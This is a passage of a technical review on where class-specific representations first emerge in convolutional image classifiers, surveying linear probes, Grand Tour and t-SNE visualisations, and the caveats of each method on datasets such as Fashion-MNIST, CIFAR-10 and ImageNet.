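# Where class-specific representations first appear in convolutional image classifiers

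## What it means for a class to appear in a layer

A convolutional neural network is a program that transforms the pixels of an image through a series of simple steps, called layers. The settings of those steps, called weights, are learned from example images. In an image classifier, the first layer responds to edges and blobs of colour, which occur in pictures of almost anything, and the last layer produces one score for each class, such as cat, truck or ankle boot. Structure specific to a class has to appear somewhere between the two, but researchers disagree about where, sometimes for the same network. Much of the disagreement arises because they interpret the question differently.

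Knowing where a class first appears has practical uses. People who want to inspect or steer a network usually begin by finding the layer where the information they care about is easiest to access, a step that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard. Engineers who reuse a trained network for a new task want to keep its general layers and retrain the specialised ones, which is why *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) looked for the transition between the two. If the class is already clear some layers before the end, the later layers are candidates for removal.

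### From pixels to class scores

The small network in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) has most of the basic parts of a convolutional image classifier. Its input is a 32 × 32 pixel colour photograph, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. It then has six convolutional layers in three pairs, with a pooling step after each pair and a classifier at the end.

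A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the kernel by the kernel's weights and adds up the results:

$$z_{p,q} = b + \sum_{m}\sum_{s,t} w_{m,s,t}\; x_{m,\,p+s,\,q+t}$$

Here $z_{p,q}$ is the output at row $p$ and column $q$, $x$ is the input, $w$ holds the kernel's weights, and $b$ is a constant. The sums run over the input's channels $m$ (three for a colour photograph) and the kernel's rows $s$ and columns $t$. Each of a layer's many kernels produces one output channel, a map with high values wherever the input resembles the kernel's pattern. "Unit" will mean one such channel, or one neuron in a layer without maps, and a unit's "activation" is the value it outputs for a given image.

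ReLU follows the convolution and replaces every negative number with zero. Without some non-linear step, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small window. With the usual 2 × 2 window, successive poolings shrink a 32 × 32 map to 16 × 16, then 8 × 8, then 4 × 4, and each remaining position depends on a larger area of the photograph.

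The last layer is fully connected, so each of its outputs is a weighted sum of all its inputs. For CIFAR-10 it has ten outputs, called logits, which are raw scores for the ten classes. Softmax turns them into probabilities by the formula $S(y_i) = e^{y_i} / \sum_j e^{y_j}$. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) describes a layer's activations geometrically. Written out in a row, the activations for one image form a vector, so each image is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has values. A layer's "representation" of a set of images is the cloud of these points. At the end of the network, the cloud's coordinates are the ten logits. To search for class structure is to look for the layer at which the points start to group by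 class.

### The networks and datasets that recur

Much of the evidence comes from two families of networks. One is VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It is a plain stack of convolutions with five max-pooling steps and three fully connected layers at the end. The 16-layer version uses 3 × 3 kernels throughout, and the number of channels grows from 64 to 512 as the maps shrink. The 16 layers are only those with weights (13 convolutional, 3 fully connected), not ReLU or pooling. Other authors count every step, so "layer 5" in one paper may be "layer 12" in another.

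*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet. Its building block is two or three layers that compute a function $F(x)$, plus a shortcut, called a residual or skip connection, that adds the block's input, so the output is $y = F(x) + x$. Each block therefore only has to learn a correction to its input. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks in four stages, and each stage is a run of blocks with maps of the same size. The maps shrink from 56 positions a side in the first stage to 28, 14 and 7 in the later ones, while the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048. After the last stage, the network averages each channel over its map, and one linear layer turns the 2,048 averages into logits.

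Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built *Fashion-MNIST* as a harder replacement for the MNIST digits, in the same format. Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset* documents both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. "ImageNet" in this literature nearly always means the subset that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, not the full collection of 14 million pictures. Each image in the subset has one label, and the categories don't overlap.

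| Dataset | Content | Images | Classes | Accuracy of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey, 28 × 28 | 70,000 | 10 | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags, grey, 28 × 28 | 70,000 | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour, 32 × 32 | 60,000 | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Colour photographs, 32 × 32 | 60,000 | 100, in 20 superclasses | 1% |
| ImageNet (2012 challenge) | Colour photographs, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,431,167 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

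### No layer adds information about the class

A network cannot add information about an image's class that the pixels lack, a limit that follows from information theory. Let $C$ be an image's class, $X$ its pixels and $L_k$ its activation vector at layer $k$. The mutual information $I(C;X)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the pixels reduces uncertainty about the class. Before the pixels are known, that uncertainty is about 3.3 bits for ten equally common classes and about 10 bits for a thousand.

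The data processing inequality concerns any three variables in a chain $A \to B \to D$, where $D$ depends on $A$ only through $B$. It states that $I(A;D) \le I(A;B)$. In a plain network each layer receives nothing except the output of the layer before, so the inequality applies at every step:

$$I(C;X) \ge I(C;L_1) \ge I(C;L_2) \ge \dots$$

Whatever anyone finds out about the class from layer 12 was therefore already in the pixels. The weights do embody a great deal of knowledge about classes, gained from other images, but they are the same for every picture, and a fixed function of the pixels cannot contain more about this picture's label than the pixels do. (Skip connections need some care. The output of a ResNet block can contain more about the class than a layer inside the block, because the shortcut goes around that layer. It still cannot contain more than the block's input.)

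The inequality allows the amount of class information to stay the same from one layer to the next, so it does not show that the information shrinks at each layer. It also does not measure how hard the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the image file written out as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information as the photograph, but a person would recognize the lion only in the photograph.

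Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made the distinction exact in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is allowed to use, and define the uncertainty that remains as the lowest average loss any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(C|L) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[L](C)\right]$$

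Usable information is the drop in this quantity when the observer sees $L$ rather than nothing. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds, but it can fail when $\mathcal{V}$ is smaller. For example, an encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader who cannot break the cipher can use almost none of it, so decrypting the message raises the usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that this kind of processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

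For image classifiers, the natural choice of $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of linear classifiers, because the network's own last layer is one. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a layer's frozen activations, then estimates that layer's usable information about the class, up to a constant. This information generally increases with depth.

Other content becomes harder to recover in later layers. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct patches of each layer's input from that layer's output, using a linear decoder on nine ImageNet networks. In seven of them, among layers with kernels larger than 1 × 1, the share of variance recovered fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. ReLU is one reason, since it maps every negative value to zero. MobileNetV2, a compact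 network, fell only to 0.66. The measure also covers everything in a layer's input, most of which is unrelated to the class. Still, losing detail while the class becomes easier to identify is broadly consistent with the inequality.

### Four senses of "class-specific"

The claim that layer 9 represents cats might mean that a linear classifier can tell cats from everything else using that layer's activations, in which case cats are "linearly separable" there. It might instead mean that pictures of cats lie close to one another in that layer's activation space. In a small example with cats and automobiles, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reduces a trained network's features to two dimensions and finds that an image's nearest neighbour belongs to the same class 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for an untrained network. Measures of neighbourhood overlap extend this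 to more neighbours and to the full space.

Separability and closeness often go together, but neither guarantees the other. If cats form two tight clumps at −1 and +1 on a line and cars form one at 0, every cat's nearest neighbour is a cat, but no single cut divides cats from cars. If the two classes are instead spread thinly over two long parallel sheets with a narrow gap between them, one cut separates them perfectly, but many images have their nearest neighbour on the other sheet.

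A stronger claim is that a single unit is selective for cats, meaning that its average activation is higher for cats than for other classes. Class selectivity indices measure this difference. Training makes each logit selective for its class but does not require hidden units to be selective. A layer can separate all the classes perfectly through a pattern of activation spread over hundreds of units, none of them clearly selective for one class.

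The remaining sense is causal, meaning that the network uses the information at layer 9 to arrive at "cat". None of the other three senses establishes this. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of work on language models, points out that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so a probe's success shows a correlation but not whether the network's predictions depend on what the probe found. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by erasing it from the activations or swapping in activations from a different image, and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

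A group of similar classes can also separate from the other classes well before its members separate from each other. In the Fashion-MNIST network of Li and colleagues, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots had split off as a group by layer 5, but the finished network still confuses some of the three with each other.

Being specific to a class is different from being specific to the training task, which Yosinski and colleagues measured. They call features general to the extent that features learned on one task are also useful for another, so the result depends on which two tasks are compared. A unit that responds to fur would help identify dozens of ImageNet's animal classes but do little for a network that classifies aircraft, so it is specific to a task but not to any class. Class-specific features can also be general, since a layer that separates cats from other classes could be reused on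 another dataset that contains cats.

### Three senses of "first"

Even after choosing a measure, we need a threshold to identify the first layer where a class appears. Alain and Bengio's results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet show how much the answer depends on that threshold. They fitted a linear probe to the input and to the output of each of the 16 residual blocks, and the probes' accuracy rose from 1% on the input to 6% after block 1, 24% after block 7, 49% after block 13 and 69% after block 16.

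If a class first appears wherever a probe can identify it better than chance, then it already appears in the raw pixels. With a thousand classes, a linear classifier on pixels that scores only 1% is still ten times better than chance. Pixels do far better on easier datasets. Xiao and colleagues report that linear classifiers on raw pixels reach about 84% on Fashion-MNIST and 91% on MNIST, where chance is 10%. Because the input already passes this threshold, it cannot show which layer a class first appears in. Comparing each layer with the same layer of an untrained network is more informative because, as Belinkov notes, even random features carry a good deal of information that a probe can extract.

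Another criterion is the first block where the probe reaches a set share of the final accuracy, which is 69%. If the share is half, the class appears at block 11, where the probe reaches 38%. If the share is 90%, it appears only at block 16, the last. No property of the network makes one share a better choice than another, yet changing the share from half to 90% moves the answer by five of the sixteen blocks.

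"First" can also mean a sudden jump. The largest single step in the ResNet-50 figures is at block 14, the start of the last stage, where accuracy goes from 49% to 59%. Two other blocks add eight points each, so the series is better described as a gradual climb. Tests of use can show a much sharper rise. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an experiment that combines the sign or phase of one image's features with the magnitudes of another's, layer by layer, and measures how often the prediction follows the image that supplied the sign or phase. In a ResNet, that share stayed near its minimum until the last few blocks, then rose sharply to 88% by the final one. In a vision transformer, which uses attention between image patches instead of convolution, the rise came in the first block. A late jump in this test means that the sign of the features starts to determine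 the prediction late in the network, though a probe might well have identified the class many blocks earlier.

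## Looking at activations layer by layer

The most direct way to look for classes is to plot each layer's activation vectors, colour each point by class, and see at which layer the colours separate. But a screen has two dimensions, while a block in the first stage of ResNet-50 outputs 256 × 56 × 56 = 802,816 values for every image. Any plot discards nearly all of this information, so what a viewer can conclude depends on what the plotting method keeps.

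Linear projections allow the firmest conclusions because each plot coordinate is a weighted sum of the layer's activations. A straight line on the plot therefore corresponds to a hyperplane in the full activation space. If a line separates two classes on the plot, they are linearly separable in that layer, at least for the images plotted. Overlap proves much less, because classes that overlap in one projection may be far apart in another.

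### The Grand Tour

The Grand Tour, which Asimov published in 1985, deals with overlap by showing the cloud from a great many sides. It starts the points turning smoothly around the origin of the full space, with a random velocity. At each moment it keeps two coordinates of the turned points and draws them. Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, write the screen position of image $i$ at time $t$ as

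$$(x_i(t),\, y_i(t)) = X_i \cdot GT_t \cdot P_2$$

where $X_i$ is the image's activation vector, $GT_t$ is the rotation at time $t$, and $P_2$ keeps the first two coordinates. If the animation runs long enough, it comes close to every possible view.

Waiting for a good view can take a long time, so the interface in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* also lets users change the projection by dragging handles. Each handle marks where one axis of the full space lands on the screen. This works best on the softmax output, where each axis stands for one class. An image that the network classifies with full confidence lands on its class's handle. If the network splits its confidence evenly between two classes, the image lands halfway between their handles.

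For Fashion-MNIST, Li and colleagues dragged the axis handles for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots into a triangle. The images with ambiguous classifications lay mostly along the edges between sandals and sneakers or between sneakers and boots, so the network usually confused two classes rather than three. Images of pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of their triangle, which shows confusion among all three classes. The axes of a hidden layer have no such clear meaning, so it makes sense to choose a view at the output and follow it back through the earlier layers.

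### Lining up one layer with the next

Following a view backwards is hard because a layer can move every point without changing anything of interest. Li and colleagues give the example of a layer that reverses the sign of its two inputs. If the animation slides each point in a straight line from its old position to its new one, the cloud collapses through the origin and opens out on the other side, even though the layer has only turned it by 180 degrees.

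Their solution uses the singular value decomposition, a theorem by which any matrix equals a rotation, a scaling of each coordinate, and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). For a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $A$,

$$xA = xU\Sigma V^{T}$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the rotations and $\Sigma$ does the scaling. The Grand Tour rotates the data anyway, so drawing $x$ is as good as drawing $xU$, and drawing $xU\Sigma V^T$ is as good as drawing $xU\Sigma$. The animation can therefore go from $xU$ to $xU\Sigma$, and each coordinate only stretches or shrinks. In the sign-reversing example $\Sigma$ leaves every coordinate alone, so the picture stands still. Convolutions are linear too, and the same trick works for them once someone writes out their very large matrices. What remains visible between layers is scaling and the effect of non-linear steps such as ReLU.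 Rotations change neither the distances between points nor their linear separability, so hiding them costs nothing here, although they matter a great deal for what single units do.

With the layers aligned, Li and colleagues took the view that separates shoes from all other classes at the softmax output, traced it back through the network, and found the separation already present at layer 5. They count every building block as a layer, including ReLU and pooling, so layer 5 comes after only a few convolutions. The result covers sandals, sneakers and boots as a group and does not show at which layer each class becomes separate.

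The demonstration used only 500 images, and when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are points, some linear projection will almost always separate the points by any labelling, even a random one. Someone free to adjust the projection at layer 5 could probably have made any 100 images stand apart. Li and colleagues instead fixed the view at the output and did not search for a projection that separated the classes at layer 5. Still, they set no threshold for "separate" and reported no error rate.

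The network was also small and purely sequential, with each layer taking input only from the one before. Li and colleagues say that networks with parallel branches would need further research.

### Pictures that preserve neighbours

t-SNE and UMAP, the two most popular alternatives, give up linearity. They try to place points so that near neighbours in the full space remain near neighbours on the screen. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how t-SNE does this. For each point $i$, it turns distances into probabilities that another point $j$ is its neighbour:

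$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_k - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The algorithm sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity. The algorithm then computes probabilities in a similar way for positions on the screen, using a curve with heavier tails, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as it can get them. UMAP builds a weighted graph of neighbours and looks for a layout with a similar graph.

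Each probability depends on a sum over all the other points, so each point's position on the screen does too. Li and colleagues show the consequences in their own MNIST classifier, which learned to recognise the digit 1 quite suddenly, at training epoch 14 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Between epochs 13 and 14 the outputs changed significantly only for images of that digit, yet all the points moved dramatically in the t-SNE and UMAP pictures. The network had begun to settle by epoch 30, but both methods still drew quite different pictures for epochs 30, 31 and 32. On Fashion-MNIST, t-SNE split sandals, sneakers and boots into separate clusters and so hid the network's confusion between them, possibly because of a badly chosen setting. UMAP set the three classes apart from the rest, but its picture did not show whether the network was confusing all three classes or only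 two of them.

The gaps between clusters are especially unreliable. Suppose the squared distance between images is 1 within a class and 4 between classes. Adding 100 to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the formula above by the same factor, which cancels. The t-SNE picture stays the same, although images of different classes are now only about 1.5% further apart than images of the same class. Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove that any clustered t-SNE picture could also have come from data with almost no gap between the clusters.

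The order of the distances survives, however, so each image keeps the same nearest neighbours. A t-SNE plot coloured by class is therefore reasonable evidence of which images are neighbours in a layer, but poor evidence of how well separated the classes are. It can also miss clusters. In one experiment, adding a single point at the centre of the data stopped the plot from showing two real clusters.

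To get some of the benefits of both approaches, Li and Scheidegger used UMAP to reduce each layer to 15 dimensions instead of two, then ran the Grand Tour on the result. They aligned two layers $X$ and $Y$ by finding the rotation $Q$ that minimises $\lVert XQ - Y\rVert^2$, which works for any pair of layers, even from different networks. This let them study GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier whose modules run several convolutions in parallel, on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

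In GoogLeNet's first layer, images clustered mainly by colour. By layer 12 of 20, in the paper's count, images of dogs facing different ways occupied different regions, and images containing people had clustered together regardless of label. By layer 17, images of dogs with people had moved towards the other dog images. Images of fish held by people joined the other fish images only at layer 19, the fully connected layer just before softmax. If UMAP represents these moves faithfully, even a single class has no one layer where it first appears, because some of its images join the others later.

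### Hidden layers before and after training

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016) trained convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons (networks with only fully connected layers) on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits cropped from colour photographs. Their t-SNE plots for each dataset all show the same 2,000 test images. They measured how well each plot separates the classes using the neighbourhood hit, the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the plot that belong to its class.

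| Dataset | What the picture shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.1% |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.8% |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 98.4% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.9% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, first hidden layer, trained | 52.8% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 67.0% |
| SVHN | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 85.0% |
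| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 53.4% |

In the MNIST rows, even a network with random weights shows ten fairly clean clusters, because the digits already form clusters as raw pixels. Someone who saw only the trained network's hidden layers might think those layers had produced the clusters. SVHN is a better test because the untrained network shows little structure and training adds a lot, much of it by the first hidden layer.

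Rauber and colleagues also followed images from layer to layer. They started each layer's t-SNE run from the first layer's projection, so that clusters would not shift arbitrarily between layers, and drew a trail for each image. In the MNIST perceptron, the clusters stayed in place across all four hidden layers, and the later layers mostly tightened them. To show changes during training, they projected activations from the convolutional network's last hidden layer at epochs 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 together. Activations from early epochs ended up in the middle and those from later epochs further out, although the algorithm was not given the epoch numbers.

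The study leaves a large gap on where class-specific representations first appear, because it visualized only the fully connected layers of the convolutional networks. Its comparison between first and last layers comes from the perceptron.

The neighbourhood hit also measures how well the classes separate in the picture, not in the layer itself. On CIFAR-10 the convolutional network classified 78.7% of the test images correctly, even though the hit for its last hidden layer was only 53.4%. The network's output is a linear function of that layer followed by softmax, so the classes must be considerably easier to separate in the layer than in the picture. Rauber and colleagues warn that a muddled picture does not show that the classes are hard to tell apart. A later section covers measures that work in the full space.

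Their most useful discovery was that each digit formed two clusters in the SVHN visualizations, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and the other of light digits on dark ones. To test whether removing this difference would help, they preprocessed the images to keep only edges and retrained the networks. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the perceptron and 0.65 for the convolutional network.

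### Directions chosen for each class

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, plotted the activations of convolutional layers and followed individual classes through them. They used a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST and a VGG network with 15 weight layers trained on CIFAR-10. They count every step of the computation as a layer, so their ResNet-50 has 177 layers. The table gives the layers at which they saw Fashion-MNIST classes separate in t-SNE plots of test images, and matches those layer numbers to the network's 16 residual blocks.

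| Classes | Separate by | Residual block |
|---|---|---|
| Trousers, and to a lesser extent bags, from everything else | Layer 17 | 1 |
| Sandals from other footwear | Layer 69 | 6 |
| Sneakers from ankle boots | Layer 101 | 9 |
| T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts from one another | Layer 173 | 16 |

The footwear rows fit well with the Grand Tour result. In the small network, shoes as a group separate from the other classes early, and in this much deeper one, the three kinds of shoe separate from each other only around the middle. Just as important, class-specific representations first appear anywhere from the first block to the last, depending on the class, even within one network and one method.

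In the CIFAR-10 network, the fourth and fifth of the 15 weight layers showed no separate clouds. Groups began to form at the eighth, but cats and dogs stayed connected until the output. Part of the difference from the Fashion-MNIST network probably comes from the starting weights, as Hoyt and Owen point out. They started the Fashion-MNIST network from weights pretrained on ImageNet and the CIFAR-10 network from random weights. The datasets and architectures also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause.

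Because individual positions in a t-SNE plot are hard to interpret, Hoyt and Owen also used the class labels to build linear views. For each class $k$, they took the activations of its images, subtracted their mean, and found the direction $\theta_k$ along which they vary most. They chose the sign of $\theta_k$ so that the class lies on its positive side relative to the average image. Plotting all images along $\theta_j$ and $\theta_k$ gives a scatterplot specific to classes $j$ and $k$. For their guided tour, they made the directions perpendicular where necessary and animated smoothly from one pair to the next.

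In the early layers, the directions for cars and trucks are nearly parallel. By the fifth weight layer they are close to perpendicular, but the two classes' activations still overlap a lot, and meaningful gaps appear only at the eighth. Trucks have positive values along the car direction at the eighth layer and negative values by the twelfth, so the layers in between move these two similar classes to opposite sides. This does not happen with planes and ships.

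The projections also revealed subclasses. In the t-SNE plots, bags formed two clusters up to the fourth residual block, and these had merged by the last one or two blocks. Sandals never formed two clear clusters under t-SNE, but their projections onto the sandal direction had two peaks in the intermediate layers, with flat sandals at one extreme and high heels at the other. In both cases the distinction faded towards the output, where the training objective does not reward it.

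### Maps of responses ordered by class

Colours on a scatterplot can distinguish ten classes but not a thousand, so *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) shows ImageNet classes as rows of a heatmap. Each column is a unit of the chosen layer, and the colour shows the unit's average response to images of that class. The rows follow WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, so all the birds are grouped together, as are all the vehicles. A unit that responds to a whole group appears as a solid band.

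To find such units for a group, they added up each unit's output over its whole map, which gives one response per image, and ranked the units by

$$R = \frac{\text{first quartile of responses to the group's images}}{\text{third quartile of responses to all other images}}$$

A value above 1 means that at least three quarters of the group's images activate the unit more strongly than three quarters of all other images do. In GoogLeNet's inception-1 layer, no unit responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, and the layer could separate only broader groups. In inception-6, the most relevant units separated wheeled vehicles from other classes. Some of these units also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because they detect a pose that vehicles and mammals share.

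Broad groups also emerged before narrower ones during training. After one epoch, AlexNet (the network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge) already mostly confused natural objects with other natural objects and artefacts with other artefacts. Narrower groups emerged from the second epoch on. Alsallakh and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to each layer and found that early layers separate the broad groups almost as well as the output does. A few visually simple classes, such as ping-pong balls, were easier to classify from GoogLeNet's intermediate layers than from its output.

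They then changed AlexNet to exploit this. They added branches to its convolutional layers and trained each branch to sort images into groups, three at the first layer and more at later ones. After training they removed the branches, so the final network had AlexNet's original structure. Top-1 error fell from 42.6% to 34.3%. Top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 19.6% to 13.0%.

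This large gain shows that early layers can learn to separate groups when training rewards them for it, but it is limited evidence about what they do in the original network. Extra training signals in the middle of a network might also help by themselves. Alsallakh and colleagues did not report a version with randomly chosen groups, which would have tested whether the hierarchy mattered.

Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025), in *ChannelExplorer*, dispute the idea behind the design. Using their layer-by-layer viewer, they observed that the early layers of many larger modern networks do not classify and only detect basic features for later layers to use. The two positions could both be right, because a linear classifier may be able to tell animals from machines using a layer of texture and colour detectors, even if nothing in the network uses the layer that way yet. Neither paper intervened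 on the early layers to test whether the network uses them to separate classes.

### Whether the eye can be trusted

People often see clusters that aren't there. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the plot appears to contain dramatic clusters. The paper also shows that the sizes of clusters in t-SNE plots mean nothing and that the distances between them may mean nothing. People can also miss structure that is there. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes its cat-and-automobile plot for the untrained network as having no visible structure, yet the nearest-neighbour score is 62%, above the 50% or so expected by chance for two equally common classes.

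Three checks would answer most of this objection. Plotting activations for images held out of training shows whether the clusters are more than memorised examples. Plotting the same layer of an untrained network shows how much structure comes from the pixels and the architecture. Shuffling the labels shows how often a plot this convincing appears by chance.

| Study | Held-out images | Untrained network |
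|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhao and Scheidegger | Compared with training images at the output only | At the output only |
| Rauber and colleagues | Yes | Last hidden layer only |
| Hoyt and Owen | Yes | No |
| Li and Scheidegger | Yes | One late layer |
| Alsallakh and colleagues | For the tables of mistakes | At the output only |

Held-out images are fairly common in these studies. Comparison with an untrained network matters most for claims about where class-specific representations first appear, but none of the studies in the table included it at every layer. In Hoyt and Owen's network, for example, trousers are distinct from other classes after the first residual block, but trousers have an unusual outline, so they may also be distinct in the raw pixels.

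None of the five studies shuffled the labels. This is less serious for t-SNE and UMAP, because the studies ran both algorithms without the labels. Noise may produce clumps, but they would not be expected to match the colours. The omission is more serious for Hoyt and Owen's class directions, which depend on the labels. In a layer with many dimensions, even a random set of images will spread out unusually far along the direction chosen to fit it, so shuffling the labels would show how much of each pattern comes from the fitting.

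Statisticians have a formal version of this test called the lineup protocol, which *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) applies to regression plots. An observer who has not seen the real plot has to pick it out from fakes made from null data. With 20 plots in total, a random guess is right 5% of the time. For a network layer, the fakes could be the same picture with shuffled colours.

Training on random labels is a more demanding check than comparison with an untrained network. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), a ResNet-18 learned random labels for CIFAR-10 from randomly altered copies of each image. In the main body of the network, an image's neighbours predicted its true class far better than chance but hardly predicted its random label. The random labels became readable only in the projector, a small set of extra layers on top. A network can therefore group images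 by true class without being trained on the true labels, so even a clear improvement over an untrained network does not prove that the labels produced the clusters.

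## Reading the class out of each layer with linear probes

A linear probe measures how well a layer separates the classes as an error rate, while viewers of a plot have to judge the separation by eye. The probe can also use hundreds or thousands of the layer's values at once. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The error rates are easy to compare between layers, but they depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the probe.

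### How to fit a probe

The researcher freezes a trained network and records the activation vector $h_k$ that layer $k$ produces for each training image. The probe for that layer is

$$f_k(h_k) = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights per class and $b$ holds one constant per class. This is the same operation that the network itself performs at its last layer. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$ when $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, so the measurement does not disturb it. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of error against depth.

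Fitting $W$ and $b$ is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Two people who fit a probe to the same activations should therefore reach the same loss, but they may stop training too early. Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) warn in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* that the usual training method can converge very slowly on these probes, and that more training steps or a different learning-rate schedule can change the results significantly.

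The error should be measured on held-out images, because a probe with enough weights can fit its training images whatever their labels are. This is a serious risk in early layers. A first-stage block of ResNet-50 outputs 802,816 values per image, so a probe for 1,000 classes would need about 803 million weights, roughly thirty times as many as the whole network has. Alain and Bengio therefore reduced the number of activations first, keeping a fixed random subset for some networks and pooling each channel's map into a single number for others.

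### Error falls gradually with depth

Alain and Bengio's smallest network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and classified MNIST digits. They put probes before and after every convolution, ReLU and pooling step. Even before training, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% through the random layers, and the first ReLU caused the largest drop. In the trained network, the error fell at every step except for a small rise just before the ReLU of the first fully connected layer.

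Simple algebra explains why ReLU matters so much. If a layer computes $Mx + c$, any linear score on its output is

$$w^{\top}(Mx + c) = (M^{\top}w)^{\top}x + w^{\top}c$$

which is also a linear score on its input. A convolution without its ReLU therefore cannot make two classes linearly separable if they were not separable already. It can make them less separable by discarding information. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove that if the linear step discards nothing, their measure of separability stays exactly the same. All the improvement has to come from non-linear steps such as ReLU and max-pooling, although the convolution determines which values the ReLU will set to zero.

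Alain and Bengio then probed two ImageNet networks. In Inception v3, a deep network with parallel branches, the probes' error fell smoothly from input to output. Each probe received 1,000 randomly chosen values, a quarter of those available at some points in the network but only about one in 426 at another. They acknowledge that this gave some layers an unfair advantage and say they found no simple fair alternative.

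For ResNet-50 they pooled each channel to one number. The table converts their validation errors to accuracies.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Values per image after pooling | Probe accuracy after each block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | | 1% |
| Stage 1 (blocks 1–3) | 256 | 6%, 11%, 12% |
| Stage 2 (blocks 4–7) | 512 | 13%, 18%, 21%, 24% |
| Stage 3 (blocks 8–13) | 1,024 | 23%, 31%, 33%, 38%, 43%, 49% |
| Stage 4 (blocks 14–16) | 2,048 | 59%, 61%, 69% |

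As the first section showed, the "first layer" on this curve depends on the threshold. It is the input for a threshold of chance accuracy, block 11 for half of the last probe's accuracy, and block 16 for 90%.

The 1% accuracy at the input may understate how much class information the pixels contain. If Alain and Bengio pooled the input the same way as the other layers, its probe received only the average red, green and blue values of each photograph.

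The later probes also had up to eight times as many input values as the first ones, but this probably explains only part of the rise in accuracy. The number of values doubles at blocks 4, 8 and 14, and accuracy jumped only at block 14. It barely changed at block 4 (from 12% to 13%) and block 8 (from 24% to 23%).

### Pooling can move the answer by several blocks

Averaging a whole map into one number preserves how strongly a pattern occurs in the photograph but not where. Goyal and colleagues kept some of the location information when they fitted linear probes to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They averaged each map down to a small grid, sized so that every layer supplied about 9,000 values.

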